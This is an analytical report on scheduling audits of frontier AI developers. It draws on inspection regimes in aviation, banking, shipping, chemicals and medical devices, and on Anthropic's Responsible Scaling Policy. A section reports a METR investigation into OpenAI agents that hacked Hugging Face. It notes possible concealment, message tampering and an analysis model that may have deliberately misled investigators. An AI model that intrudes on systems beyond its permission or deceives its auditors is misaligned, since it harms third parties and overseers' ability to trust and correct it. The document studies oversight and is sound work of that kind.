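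Frequent releases also undermine the assumption that faults are equally likely to start at any time. Suppose two companies are audited every twelve months, and each releases a model that introduces a fault. If the first company releases its model a month after an audit and the second releases its model a month before one, the fault lasts eleven months at the first company before the next audit, but only one month at the second. This is a reason to consider release dates when scheduling audits.

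### The intervals that researchers propose

Homewood and colleagues compare ways to time a compliance review. Ad hoc reviews are easy to fit around other work because a company can commission them whenever it likes. But it might choose moments when it expects to do well, and outsiders can't be sure that another review will follow. Calendar-based reviews solve that problem, but they can lead to "review-time behavior", in which employees temporarily change how they work because they know a review is coming.

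Event-based reviews make the same behaviour useful, because employees take most care when the risk is highest, for example before a release. However, companies are likely to resist reviews that could delay a release, and problems can develop unnoticed during long periods without a triggering event.

Homewood and colleagues suggest ad hoc reviews for companies that mainly want to save money, and reviews every twelve months for both of their more demanding options. They chose twelve months because they doubt that the benefits of more frequent reviews would outweigh the extra cost and the fatigue for the organisation under review. They made this judgement without estimating the costs or benefits in numbers, and they note that annual reviews are standard in many industries.

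Gomez and colleagues are more willing to accept intervals shorter than twelve months, but they are writing about internal audit, by a team that reports to the company's board. Such a team already knows the company and can move between areas more easily than an outside auditor. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between how often the team revises its audit plan and how often it audits each area. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, requires auditors to reassess risks at least once a year, and recommends reviewing that assessment at least every three months in organisations that change quickly. An outside auditor could similarly keep the yearly audit but check every quarter whether its scope or date should change.

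Internal auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits a suitable baseline for an AI developer's governance and its more stable systems. They would reserve six-monthly or quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas, especially those that change fastest, and for after a serious incident. Repeated audits at that point can confirm that the fixes are still working. For unexpected problems, they recommend rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks, which give less assurance than a full audit.

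They report that quarterly audits are uncommon even in high-risk industries. A formal audit often takes several weeks and takes up the time of the engineers and safety staff whose work the auditors examine. Schuett, an AI governance researcher whom they cite, calls the result of too many audits "assurance fatigue". If each audit lasted as long as a rapid review, staff on a quarterly schedule would spend about half the year or more under audit. Brundage and colleagues say that outside audits at the second assurance level take at least months, so a six-month interval could leave little time to correct problems before the next audit.

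Fatigue can also make audits less effective if staff start giving routine answers or auditors stop looking closely. In the invented example, shortening the interval from twelve months to six does not change the total cost as long as audits find every fault. If the heavier workload meant that audits found only half the faults, the yearly cost would rise from $6 million to $10 million.

### Scheduled or random dates

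If staff behave differently when they expect a review, a regulator could keep the date secret. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) uses a mathematical model to work out when that helps. In the model, the quality of a company's product is either high or low and changes at random. The company's effort makes high quality more likely, but it is costly and outsiders can't see it. The company earns more when it has a good reputation. The regulator wants the company to make a full effort at all times, and can pay for an inspection that reveals the current quality to the public.

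With scheduled inspections, the company has the least reason to make an effort just after a visit, because the next one is far away and quality may change again before then, whatever the company does now. The regulator must keep the interval short enough to motivate the company even at that point. If inspections are equally likely at any time, the company's motivation never drops like this, so the regulator can inspect less often.

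Random inspections can be much further apart on average than scheduled ones and still maintain full effort. Let λ be the rate at which quality changes, ρ the rate at which the company discounts future income and k the cost of effort, and let q = k(ρ + λ)/λ. The longest scheduled interval that maintains full effort is ln(1/q)/(ρ + λ), while the longest average gap between random inspections is (1 − q)/(q(ρ + λ)). In one of the paper's illustrations, λ is 1, ρ is 0.1 and k is 0.2. If time is in years, scheduled inspections can then be at most 1.4 years apart, while random ones can average 3.2 years apart.

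Random dates are less suitable when the regulator mainly wants information, because some inspections will come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. Varas and colleagues find that scheduled inspections are best when information is very valuable compared with the cost of inspecting, or when the company needs little encouragement to maintain quality. Random inspections are best when maintaining quality is expensive, or when quality changes so fast that the company could improve it just in time for a scheduled visit. Fines make scheduled dates more suitable, since they give the company another reason to maintain quality.

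If the regulator needs both information and a way to motivate the company, the best policy can be to follow each inspection with a "holiday" from inspections, then inspect some companies immediately and the others at random times. In another of the paper's examples, again with time in years, the holiday lasts about two months. The regulator then inspects roughly a quarter of the companies immediately, and the rest wait another nine months on average. Companies get a holiday whether their results were good or bad, because its purpose is to avoid inspecting again before there is much to learn.

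Self-reporting strengthens the case for scheduled dates. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator that wants a company to disclose its own compliance failures. In the model, regular inspections work best, with a pause while the company is reporting a failure. Current AI laws require developers to report certain serious incidents, but not every failure to follow their safety frameworks, so this result only partly applies to AI developers.

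An AI regulator has reasons to use both scheduled audits and unannounced checks. Outsiders know little about how frontier developers manage their risks, so a thorough scheduled audit provides valuable information. But if staff know an auditor is coming, they can fill in missing records or revive a neglected approval procedure within days. Short unannounced checks would test those things better. The main audit required in Illinois can't be a surprise, because the developer hires the auditor.

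Random checks would also be harder to run fairly in an industry with so few companies. Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator keeps to its random schedule. A regulator with hundreds of companies can show that it does so by inspecting a fixed share of them every year. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one that received two surprise visits in a row might reasonably suspect that the regulator had singled it out.

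## Audits triggered by events, and checks that run continuously

Unlike scheduled or surprise audits, event-triggered audits and automated monitoring respond to what the developer is doing at the time. But both depend on someone deciding beforehand which changes matter, and nobody has yet found a good general rule for deciding this.

### Three speeds of checking

Brundage and colleagues propose three kinds of check, matched to how fast each part of a company changes. The deep examination, once or twice a year, would cover security, governance, safety culture, and the procedures for approving releases and handling incidents. A review after a training run, release or incident would assess whether the company applied its controls and made a sensible decision about the risk. Software would log changes in a live service's settings, behaviour and use, and alert the auditor when the service departs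 from what the auditor approved.

Besides speed, the timing should depend on how much a change could add to the risk and how much assurance the audit is meant to give. A lead auditor would combine the evidence from all three kinds of check. For example, an alert might show that a filter had been switched off. Auditors could then use a short review to establish who approved the change, and the next yearly examination to find out why the approval procedure allowed it.

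Even unreliable daily monitoring can shorten the detection delay. By the formula for imperfect audits, a daily check that has a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault still finds it after 9.5 days on average. But this assumes the monitor can detect the fault at all. A monitor that only sends test questions through the public chatbot will never find a missing filter on contractors' chats, however often it runs.

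False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a monitor tracks 50 measurements a day, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. The auditor would receive about 18 false alarms a year. If each one led to a full review, the developer would almost always be under review. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting, so auditors should probably respond to most alerts by asking the developer about them first.

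### When an audit conclusion lapses

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification," in which an audit's conclusions can lapse. The auditor lists the assumptions behind each conclusion and the changes that would count as material. The company keeps its records current and warns the auditor of changes in advance. After a material change, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until it has reviewed the change. A simpler alternative is to give every certificate an expiry date.

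Suppose an auditor certifies in January that a developer's chatbot reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. The certificate applies to version 5 of the model, with a particular filter, on the developer's own website. In March, the developer tells the auditor that it will soon switch to version 5.1, which was trained further on writing code. That training could have weakened the model's refusals, so the auditor flags the certificate on the day of the switch and repeats the weapons tests. It doesn't repeat its interviews about governance, because the update didn't affect governance. If version 5.1 performs as well as version 5, the auditor restores the certificate with the new version number. If it performs worse, the auditor downgrades the certificate, and the developer can strengthen the filter and ask for another test.

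In May, the developer starts selling version 5.1 through another company's cloud service, which uses a different filter. The model is the same, but the certificate does not cover the new service. If the developer doesn't tell the auditor, customers of the cloud service may wrongly rely on the certificate. An expiry date would at least limit how long they could do so, even if nobody reported the change. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public website with each company's latest audit conclusions, so that customers could see when a certificate had lapsed.

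Parts of this already happen. In 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). With a scope like that, a developer doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment for every small update. When Anthropic revised a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed both versions, and METR would decide whether any later changes were material enough to need another review.

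Certificates that lapse easily have a drawback, however. If a developer updates its model every month and each review takes two weeks, the certificate will be under review about half the time.

### How Anthropic's triggers have changed

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included rules since 2023 for when to reassess the company's models. The early rules applied to Anthropic's own tests, but a regulator would need similar rules for when to start an audit.

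In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing that would have produced the same model without any improvements in training methods. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and new tools.

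Anthropic combined the fourfold rule with a safety margin. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could reach at most four sixths of the dangerous level by the next. Training could continue while staff ran the tests, because effective compute would have to grow by another 50% before the model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the stronger safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

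The company found this hard to carry out. In October 2024, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. It therefore gave itself more time after missing a deadline, although more thorough tests may well have justified the longer interval.

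Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, so several small upgrades could together trigger an assessment. The official responsible for the policy could also order a full assessment at any time.

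Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models together. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not there has been a release. Each report must describe the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication.

Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, either by automating research or by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic decides whether either condition applies. Neither condition covers a serious incident, a weakened safeguard or a change of leadership, so the public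 analysis of those could wait up to six months for the next Risk Report.

The policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Anthropic went beyond this minimum when it had METR review part of the February report, even though it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher.

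For a full external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviews can take longer to appear. METR's review of the February report came out on 8 May, more than two months after the report itself.

Anthropic will also commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is close to a compliance audit, but it does not examine whether the decisions were sound. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the extra transparency of the Risk Reports but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

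### Why material change has no agreed definition

Financial auditors can measure the size of an error in money and compare it with the company's profit, but AI auditors have no common unit for changes in risk. Effective compute was Anthropic's best attempt at one, but it could not measure the effect of fine-tuning and new tools, so Anthropic counted months instead. It said it did not yet have a more precise measure.

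Even a better measure of capability would miss some important changes. For example, exempting a group of users from a filter does not change the model's capability. Brundage and colleagues add that a model's behaviour can change subtly or gradually, so a series of seemingly trivial updates may together undermine an audit's conclusion. AI companies also update their systems far more often than most regulated industries change their products, so a threshold low enough to catch gradual changes would require constant reviews.

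A change can also affect only some of an audit's conclusions. If a developer gives its model access to a web browser, an auditor may need to reassess the risk of cyberattacks, but not who can enter the server building. A single threshold for the whole company would therefore be too sensitive for some conclusions and not sensitive enough for others.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to settle on a definition. The company changed it in April 2026 and again in July. Under the second change, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research have also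 saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

Developers and auditors also have opposite interests in the definition of a material change, since a stricter one means more interruptions for the developer and more paid work for the auditor. Until there is a standard, an auditor could list the changes that would undermine each conclusion and treat them as material unless the developer shows otherwise.

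### Possible triggers for an audit

How soon a review should start depends on how quickly harm could follow and how quickly the evidence might disappear.

| Event | Who is likely to notice first | When a review should start | How a developer could avoid triggering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Staff during development; the public at release | Before release or wide internal use | Call it a minor update, or keep it internal |
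| Capability threshold | The developer's own testers | Before training or wider use continues | Test the model too gently |
| Weaker safeguards | The engineers who make the change; perhaps nobody, if it is an accident | Before a planned change; within days of discovering an accidental one | Describe the change as temporary or limited |
| Serious incident | The developer, the victim or outside researchers | Within days, with evidence preserved immediately | Classify the incident as minor |
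| New leaders or owners | The public, for a sale or a new chief executive; only staff, for a safety team | Within weeks, with a second look some months later | Move authority without changing job titles |

A regulator can compare each new model with the last one audited, much as Anthropic did in 2025, so that version numbers don't matter. Internal models are harder to handle. Anthropic's 30 days begin when the company determines that a model poses greater risks, so a slow decision delays the deadline. A regulator could instead start the 30 days when staff first use the model.

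Developers can fail to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model trained to refuse harmful requests might fail a test of a dangerous capability that it does have. A year later, it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer. To deal with this uncertainty, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under a similar rule, inconclusive tests would also trigger an audit.

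A change to a safeguard cannot trigger an audit if nobody knows about it. Anthropic did not notice the gap in its biological-weapon filters for eleven months, and after disclosing it, the company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the August blog post. Finding faults like this still requires scheduled audits that include some areas where nobody suspects a problem.

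If every reported incident led to an audit, developers would have a reason to report fewer incidents. The penalty for hiding an incident therefore has to be considerably larger than the cost and embarrassment of an audit.

Aviation offers a precedent for reviewing an organisation after its leadership changes. Brundage and colleagues note that an approved aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. When an AI developer's head of safety leaves, an auditor could quickly check that someone with real authority has taken over each of that person's duties. There would be little else to examine at first, so a fuller review would be more informative after the new leaders had made a few release decisions.

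### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which led to a third-party review by METR on terms it had agreed with OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail.

METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July, 16 days after the end of the period under investigation, and on-site work began that evening. The team had two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR published its report on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement.

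The investigation was quick partly because its scope was narrow. It covered seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. METR did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

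METR had proposed a broader investigation the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder, investigators would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. Narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. It is sensible to start with those after an incident, but the public would need the broader investigation to learn whether the same thing could happen again.

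METR received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their work, including their reasoning. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

At first, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much larger set for the third visit. If METR had stopped after the planned two days, it would have based its conclusions on just over a fifth of the transcripts it eventually reviewed. An auditor investigating an incident therefore needs the right to ask for more evidence and to come back.

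The evidence also has to stay intact until the auditor arrives. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, nine days before its agreement with METR. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages before they were copied, but could not rule it out. A rule on audits after incidents should require developers to preserve evidence immediately, before anyone has chosen an auditor.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. Using another developer's model would avoid that conflict, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential data.

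METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. An auditor with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about whether the next company would give it access.

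## How aviation, banking, shipping and other industries schedule inspections

METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI agreed to give it access. Aviation authorities, bank examiners and port inspectors don't need a company's agreement, and they have decades of experience in deciding how often to inspect. An airline, a small bank or a ship with a good record can go longer between full inspections. Chemical regulators base the interval more on how much harm a site could do than on its record, while medical device makers are audited every year, however well they perform.

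Government officials carry out most of these checks. Medical-device makers are an exception, because the law requires them to hire private auditing firms, much as Illinois will require of AI developers. Airlines undergo audits by their own trade association in addition to government inspections.

### The European rule for airlines

In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012) requires the national aviation authority that certified an airline to oversee it in cycles of no more than 24 months (rule ARO.GEN.305). Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. In each cycle, officials carry out audits and inspections, some without warning, and meet the airline's accountable manager, the executive who answers to the authority for the airline's compliance.

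The authority may extend the cycle to 36 months if, over the previous 24 months:

- the airline effectively identified hazards and managed the risks from them;
- the airline showed continuously that it had full control over all changes;
- the authority issued no level 1 findings, the most serious kind; and
- the airline made every correction within the time the authority allowed.

The limit rises to 48 months if the airline also reports continuously on its safety performance and compliance through a system the authority has approved.

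An airline with a dozen less serious problems, called level 2 findings, could still get a 36-month cycle if it corrected all of them in time and met the other conditions. The airline has up to three months to correct level 2 findings, and the authority can allow longer if it accepts the airline's plan. Level 1 findings are more serious and include falsifying documents to keep a certificate, having no accountable manager, and refusing inspectors access after two written requests. The authority must respond to level 1 findings immediately by limiting or stopping the airline's activities.

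It makes sense to reward corrections and not just an absence of findings, because an airline that has corrected a dozen problems has shown that it can, while an absence of findings may only mean that the inspector was careless. However, the requirement to correct problems on time is weakened by extensions, since a late correction still counts as on time if the authority extended the deadline.

None of the conditions is about accidents, which are too rare to show how safe a single airline is. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 for airlines on the register of its audit scheme and 2.55 for other airlines. An airline that makes 200,000 flights a year would have a 68% chance of going two years without an accident at the lower rate, and a 36% chance at the higher rate. Two years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that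 the airline was one of the safer ones, so the authority has to look at how the airline manages its risks.

### What shortens the cycle or leads to an extra audit

The authority may shorten the cycle if there is evidence that the airline's safety performance has declined. The rule does not define a decline or require the authority to act on one, so the decision depends largely on the inspectors' judgement.

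In its guidance for national authorities, collected in *Regulation (EU) 965/2012 on air operations* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks inspectors to be especially alert in the first few months of a new operation, and to increase technical surveillance if the company gets into financial difficulty. Signs of difficulty include large lay-offs, late wages, a shortage of spare parts and falling training standards. Some of these break no safety rule, but a company short of money may start to economise on safety.

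An airline on a 48-month cycle can't put off scrutiny of a major change until its next scheduled audit. If a change needs the authority's approval, officials first audit the airline, but the audit covers only the change. The airline must also report changes of key managers, and the authority can interview the replacements. A new company name alone doesn't lead to an audit.

This procedure works because aviation rules specify which changes need approval. AI auditors still have no agreed definition of a material change, so a long interval between scheduled audits would be riskier for an AI developer than for an airline.

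### What happens during a four-year cycle

Under a 48-month cycle, the authority must audit all of the airline's processes, from crew training to the handling of dangerous goods, within four years. It can spread the work over many visits, so inspectors may come more often than once every four years.

EASA's guidance asks for at least one audit on the airline's premises in each cycle. When asked whether officials could do all the other audits from their own offices, EASA left the number of site visits up to the national authority, which should consider its confidence in the airline, past results and the risks involved (*AMC2 ARO.GEN.305(c) Oversight programme*, 2014). A trusted airline can therefore have both a longer cycle and fewer visits within it.

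The guidance also limits the gap between two audits of the same process to the length of the cycle. In February 2025, EASA stopped applying that limit to the companies it directly oversees that manage aircraft airworthiness, for example by planning maintenance. It argued that the limit prevented inspectors from planning audits around the greatest risks, and it planned to delete the limit from its general guidance for these companies. Inspectors must still cover every process in every cycle, but they could examine a process at the start of one 24-month cycle and at the end of the next, almost four years later. If both cycles lasted 48 months, the gap could approach eight years. The Illinois Act has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it doesn't define "annually".

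Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC1 CAMO.B.305(d) Oversight programme*, an airworthiness-management company on a cycle longer than 24 months should have at least one inspection focused on a particular area of the company every 12 months. If the results show a decline in safety or compliance, the authority should go back to a cycle of 24 months or less. Before it allows a cycle of more than 36 months, it should also agree with the company on what the continuous reports will contain.

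The UK Civil Aviation Authority normally reviews each airline's management, safety performance and compliance every year. It uses a long audit cycle to reduce the number of detailed audits, and uses the annual review to check that the airline still deserves that cycle.

Without these yearly inspections, a fault in a process audited every 48 months would go undetected for two years on average, assuming that the audits find every fault and are the only other check. The inspections can't cover every process, but they give the authority a chance to notice that the company is getting worse.

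### Private audits of airlines

IATA's own audit scheme, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), checks airlines against 916 standards. IATA requires its members to stay on the IOSA register, which listed 449 airlines in May 2026, including 94 that were not members.

The accident rates of registered airlines look low, but they can't show how many accidents the audits prevent. IATA has an interest in promoting its scheme, and airlines that choose to join may already be safer.

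European aviation authorities can take private audits of airlines into account when they plan their own. Under EASA's guidance, the private scheme must be independent and systematic, and officials must have access to its results and be able to match its scope to the legal requirements. The interval between private audits must also be compatible with the government's cycle. The authority can then avoid rechecking items that a private audit has covered, but it should not decide how closely to oversee an airline based on private audits alone.

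IATA has changed the content of its audits more readily than their timing. In 2022, it began tailoring each audit to the airline's risks. It carried out 229 of these audits in 2025 and reports that they found twice as many failures on average as conventional audits, even though they covered fewer standards. IATA also changed its audit methods and the skills it expects of auditors, so the improvement may not come from the tailoring alone. If auditors did find twice the share of existing faults, the formula for imperfect audits implies that the average detection delay would fall by more than half, compared with exactly half if IATA had halved the interval instead.

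IATA (2023) kept the renewal period unchanged when it introduced the new method. It mentioned that high performers might later get longer periods, based on an assessment of how well each airline's safety systems work, so it started gathering the evidence for extensions before offering any.

IATA can also invalidate an airline's audit early. Its *IOSA Program Manual* (2024) allows this if the airline loses its operating certificate, if it takes part in a merger or takeover, or if IATA discovers that the auditor had a conflict of interest. After a merger, IATA decides when the next audit should take place.

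### Banks in the United States

American law requires a full, on-site government examination of every federally insured bank at least once every 12 months. The limit is 18 months for banks with less than $3 billion in assets that meet certain conditions, according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). The $3 billion threshold was still in force in August 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *U.S Code*.

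To qualify, a bank must have plenty of capital to absorb losses. Examiners must have found it well managed at the last examination and given it one of the top two overall ratings. It must not be under a formal enforcement order or have come under new control in the previous 12 months, because the old rating is a less reliable guide to how the bank will behave under a new owner.

The overall rating runs from 1 (best) to 5. It is called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

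Congress has gradually opened the exception to more banks. At first, a bank could have no more than $100 million in assets and needed the top rating, according to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. The size limit had reached $500 million by 2015, when a new law doubled it to $1 billion, as the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC explained when they changed their rules. By 2019, the limit was $3 billion, thirty times the original, but the longer interval was still 18 months.

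The accounting firm Forvis Mazars describes the evidence behind one of these increases in *The Reduction of Regulatory Compliance Examinations for Financial Institutions*. The FDIC found that, among banks with less than $1 billion in assets between 1985 and 2011, those rated 1 or 2 failed within five years at one seventh the rate of those rated 3, 4 or 5. The ratio was similar for banks with less than $500 million and those with $500 million to $1 billion. The analysis therefore suggested that waiting six more months between examinations was unlikely to make well-rated banks in the larger group less safe.

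The comparison shows that ratings help predict failure, but it is not direct evidence that longer intervals are harmless, because examiners were still visiting the well-rated banks during those years and may have prevented some failures. To find out whether longer intervals are harmless, researchers have to compare similar banks with different examination schedules.

Between visits, the regulators also rely on the detailed financial reports that banks file every quarter, and examiners can come sooner if the figures worry them. govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1820* also allows the FDIC's board to order a special examination when it needs to determine a bank's condition for insurance purposes.

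A bank with $3 billion or more in assets cannot qualify for the longer interval, however good its record. Larger banks generally do more damage when they fail, so the size limit roughly accounts for potential harm. The European airline rule has no size limit, so even the largest airline can qualify for a 48-month cycle.

### Foreign ships in port

A country can inspect foreign ships that call at its ports. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), an agreement among European countries and Canada, coordinates these inspections so that ships don't face a new one in every port. According to the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship becomes due 5 to 6 months after its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months.

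Officials may inspect a ship during this window and must do so once it has closed. If a ship stays outside the region past the limit, officials inspect it at its next port call, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*.

A ship's risk profile includes features such as its age and type, its history, and the records of the organisations responsible for it. According to the shipping association BIMCO (2018), a ship is high risk if it scores at least five points on a standard calculation. Two or more detentions in the past 36 months add one point, and a poorly performing shipping company adds two. The profile determines when an inspection is due and how thorough it will be.

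The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists the conditions a ship must meet, all of them, to count as low risk. It must have had at least one inspection in the region in the past 36 months, with no more than five defects at each inspection. The country where it is registered must have a good record and have undergone an international audit. The shipping company must also perform well, and so must the "recognised organisation", usually a private classification society, that surveys the ship on that country's behalf.

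The last condition is unusual because it makes a ship's inspection schedule depend partly on the quality of its private auditor. An AI regulator could similarly refuse a longer interval to any developer whose auditor had missed serious faults elsewhere.

*New Inspection Regime* (2010), from the marine insurer UK P&I Club, explains that the shipping company's score is calculated by comparing the defects and detentions across its fleet over the past 36 months with the average for all ships inspected under the agreement.

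Suppose officials last inspected a low-risk ship 20 months ago and don't expect to inspect it again for at least four months. Inspectors in another port then detain two ships owned by the same company, and the company's performance rating drops. This moves the first ship from low risk to standard risk. Its inspection window as a standard-risk ship closed eight months ago, so officials must inspect it at its next port call, although nothing on board has changed. The reclassification could happen overnight, because the database updates every night.

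Serious events can also lead to an early inspection. The Paris MoU requires one after an "overriding factor", the most serious kind of event, such as a collision on the way to port. After an "unexpected factor", such as a complaint from the crew, officials decide whether to inspect. In both cases, the interval until the next periodic inspection restarts from the date of the extra one.

### Chemical sites

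The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 sorts sites into two tiers by the amount of dangerous material they hold. For example, a site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and one with at least 25 tonnes is in the upper tier. Government inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years.

National authorities can set other intervals if they base their inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the sites' accident hazards. The appraisal must consider the possible effects on people and the environment as well as the company's record of compliance, so a good record can affect the schedule but can't determine it alone. The directive sets no maximum interval for these programmes.

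Inspectors must investigate serious complaints, accidents and near misses as soon as possible, whatever the schedule. If an inspection uncovers an important breach, they must return within six months to check whether the company has corrected it. The Illinois Act does not include this follow-up step.

The closest equivalent in AI law to a threshold in tonnes is a threshold for training compute, such as Illinois's 10²⁶ operations. A tonne of chlorine is equally poisonous every year, but better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so a regulator that sorted AI developers by compute would have to keep revising the tiers.

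### Medical-device makers

European governments leave most audits of medical-device makers to notified bodies, which are mainly private firms that governments designate and manufacturers pay. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, a notified body must audit a manufacturer's quality system at least once every 12 months, even if the manufacturer has a good record.

The notified body must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It must test samples of the product and may visit important suppliers. Europe introduced these visits after a scandal over the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which had filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone and hidden the evidence before its auditors' scheduled visits.

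Five years between surprise visits gives staff a long time to hide a fault. If the visits were exactly five years apart and staff hid the fault at every scheduled audit, it would last two and a half years on average before a surprise visit could expose it.

Still, the arrangement shows that an auditor can make surprise visits to the company that hired it. The notified body keeps its plan for unannounced visits secret, and the manufacturer has to accept them as part of the certification. A future AI law could similarly require developers' contracts with their auditors to allow short unannounced visits between the yearly audits.

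Manufacturers must also tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. The notified body then decides whether another audit is needed. This gives a private auditor a role similar to the aviation authority's, although the auditor depends on the manufacturer for its fees.

### What AI regulators don't yet have

Older industries have long records for judging whether a company is unusually safe. The FDIC could compare bank failures over 26 years. Port officials can compare one company's ships with all others inspected in the region. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a single bad audit would change the industry average considerably, and even the best of them might not be safe enough.

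Inspectors in these industries also use detailed standards that the company being inspected doesn't set. A bank can't choose its own definition of "well capitalised", and an airline can't decide that missing documents are acceptable. AI developers still write much of their own standard. If a regulator offered a longer interval to developers with no serious findings, one with a vague safety framework could therefore qualify more easily than one that had made precise promises.

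Past performance is more informative when a company changes slowly. Many aircraft stay in service for decades, so an airline's record over 24 months usually covers much the same fleet it will fly next year. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in the same period.

Parts of the aviation rule, however, do not depend on long records or a stable fleet. An auditor could check whether an AI developer identifies hazards, controls changes and corrects problems on time, even if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. The condition about controlling changes may be particularly useful because an AI audit can go out of date quickly.

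### The schedules compared

The size of the reward varies by industry. A well-rated small bank can go 1.5 times as long between inspections as other banks, an airline's inspection cycle can be twice the normal length, and a low-risk ship can go three times as long as a standard one.

Under the square-root formula, if nothing else changes, lengthening the interval by half requires about 56% fewer faults, doubling it requires 75% fewer, and tripling it requires 89% fewer. In the FDIC's data, well-rated banks failed 86% less often than the others. If 12 months were right for the weaker banks and failures were a fair guide to hidden faults, that difference would more than justify 18 months for the well-rated ones. Congress may have been cautious because a rating can go out of date before the next examination.

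| Industry and examiner | Base interval | Longest interval | Conditions for the longer interval | Who decides | What cancels the extension or brings an earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK airlines; government | 24 months to cover every process | 36 months, or 48 with continuous reporting | Hazards managed, changes controlled, no level 1 findings, corrections on time | The aviation authority | Evidence that safety performance has declined |
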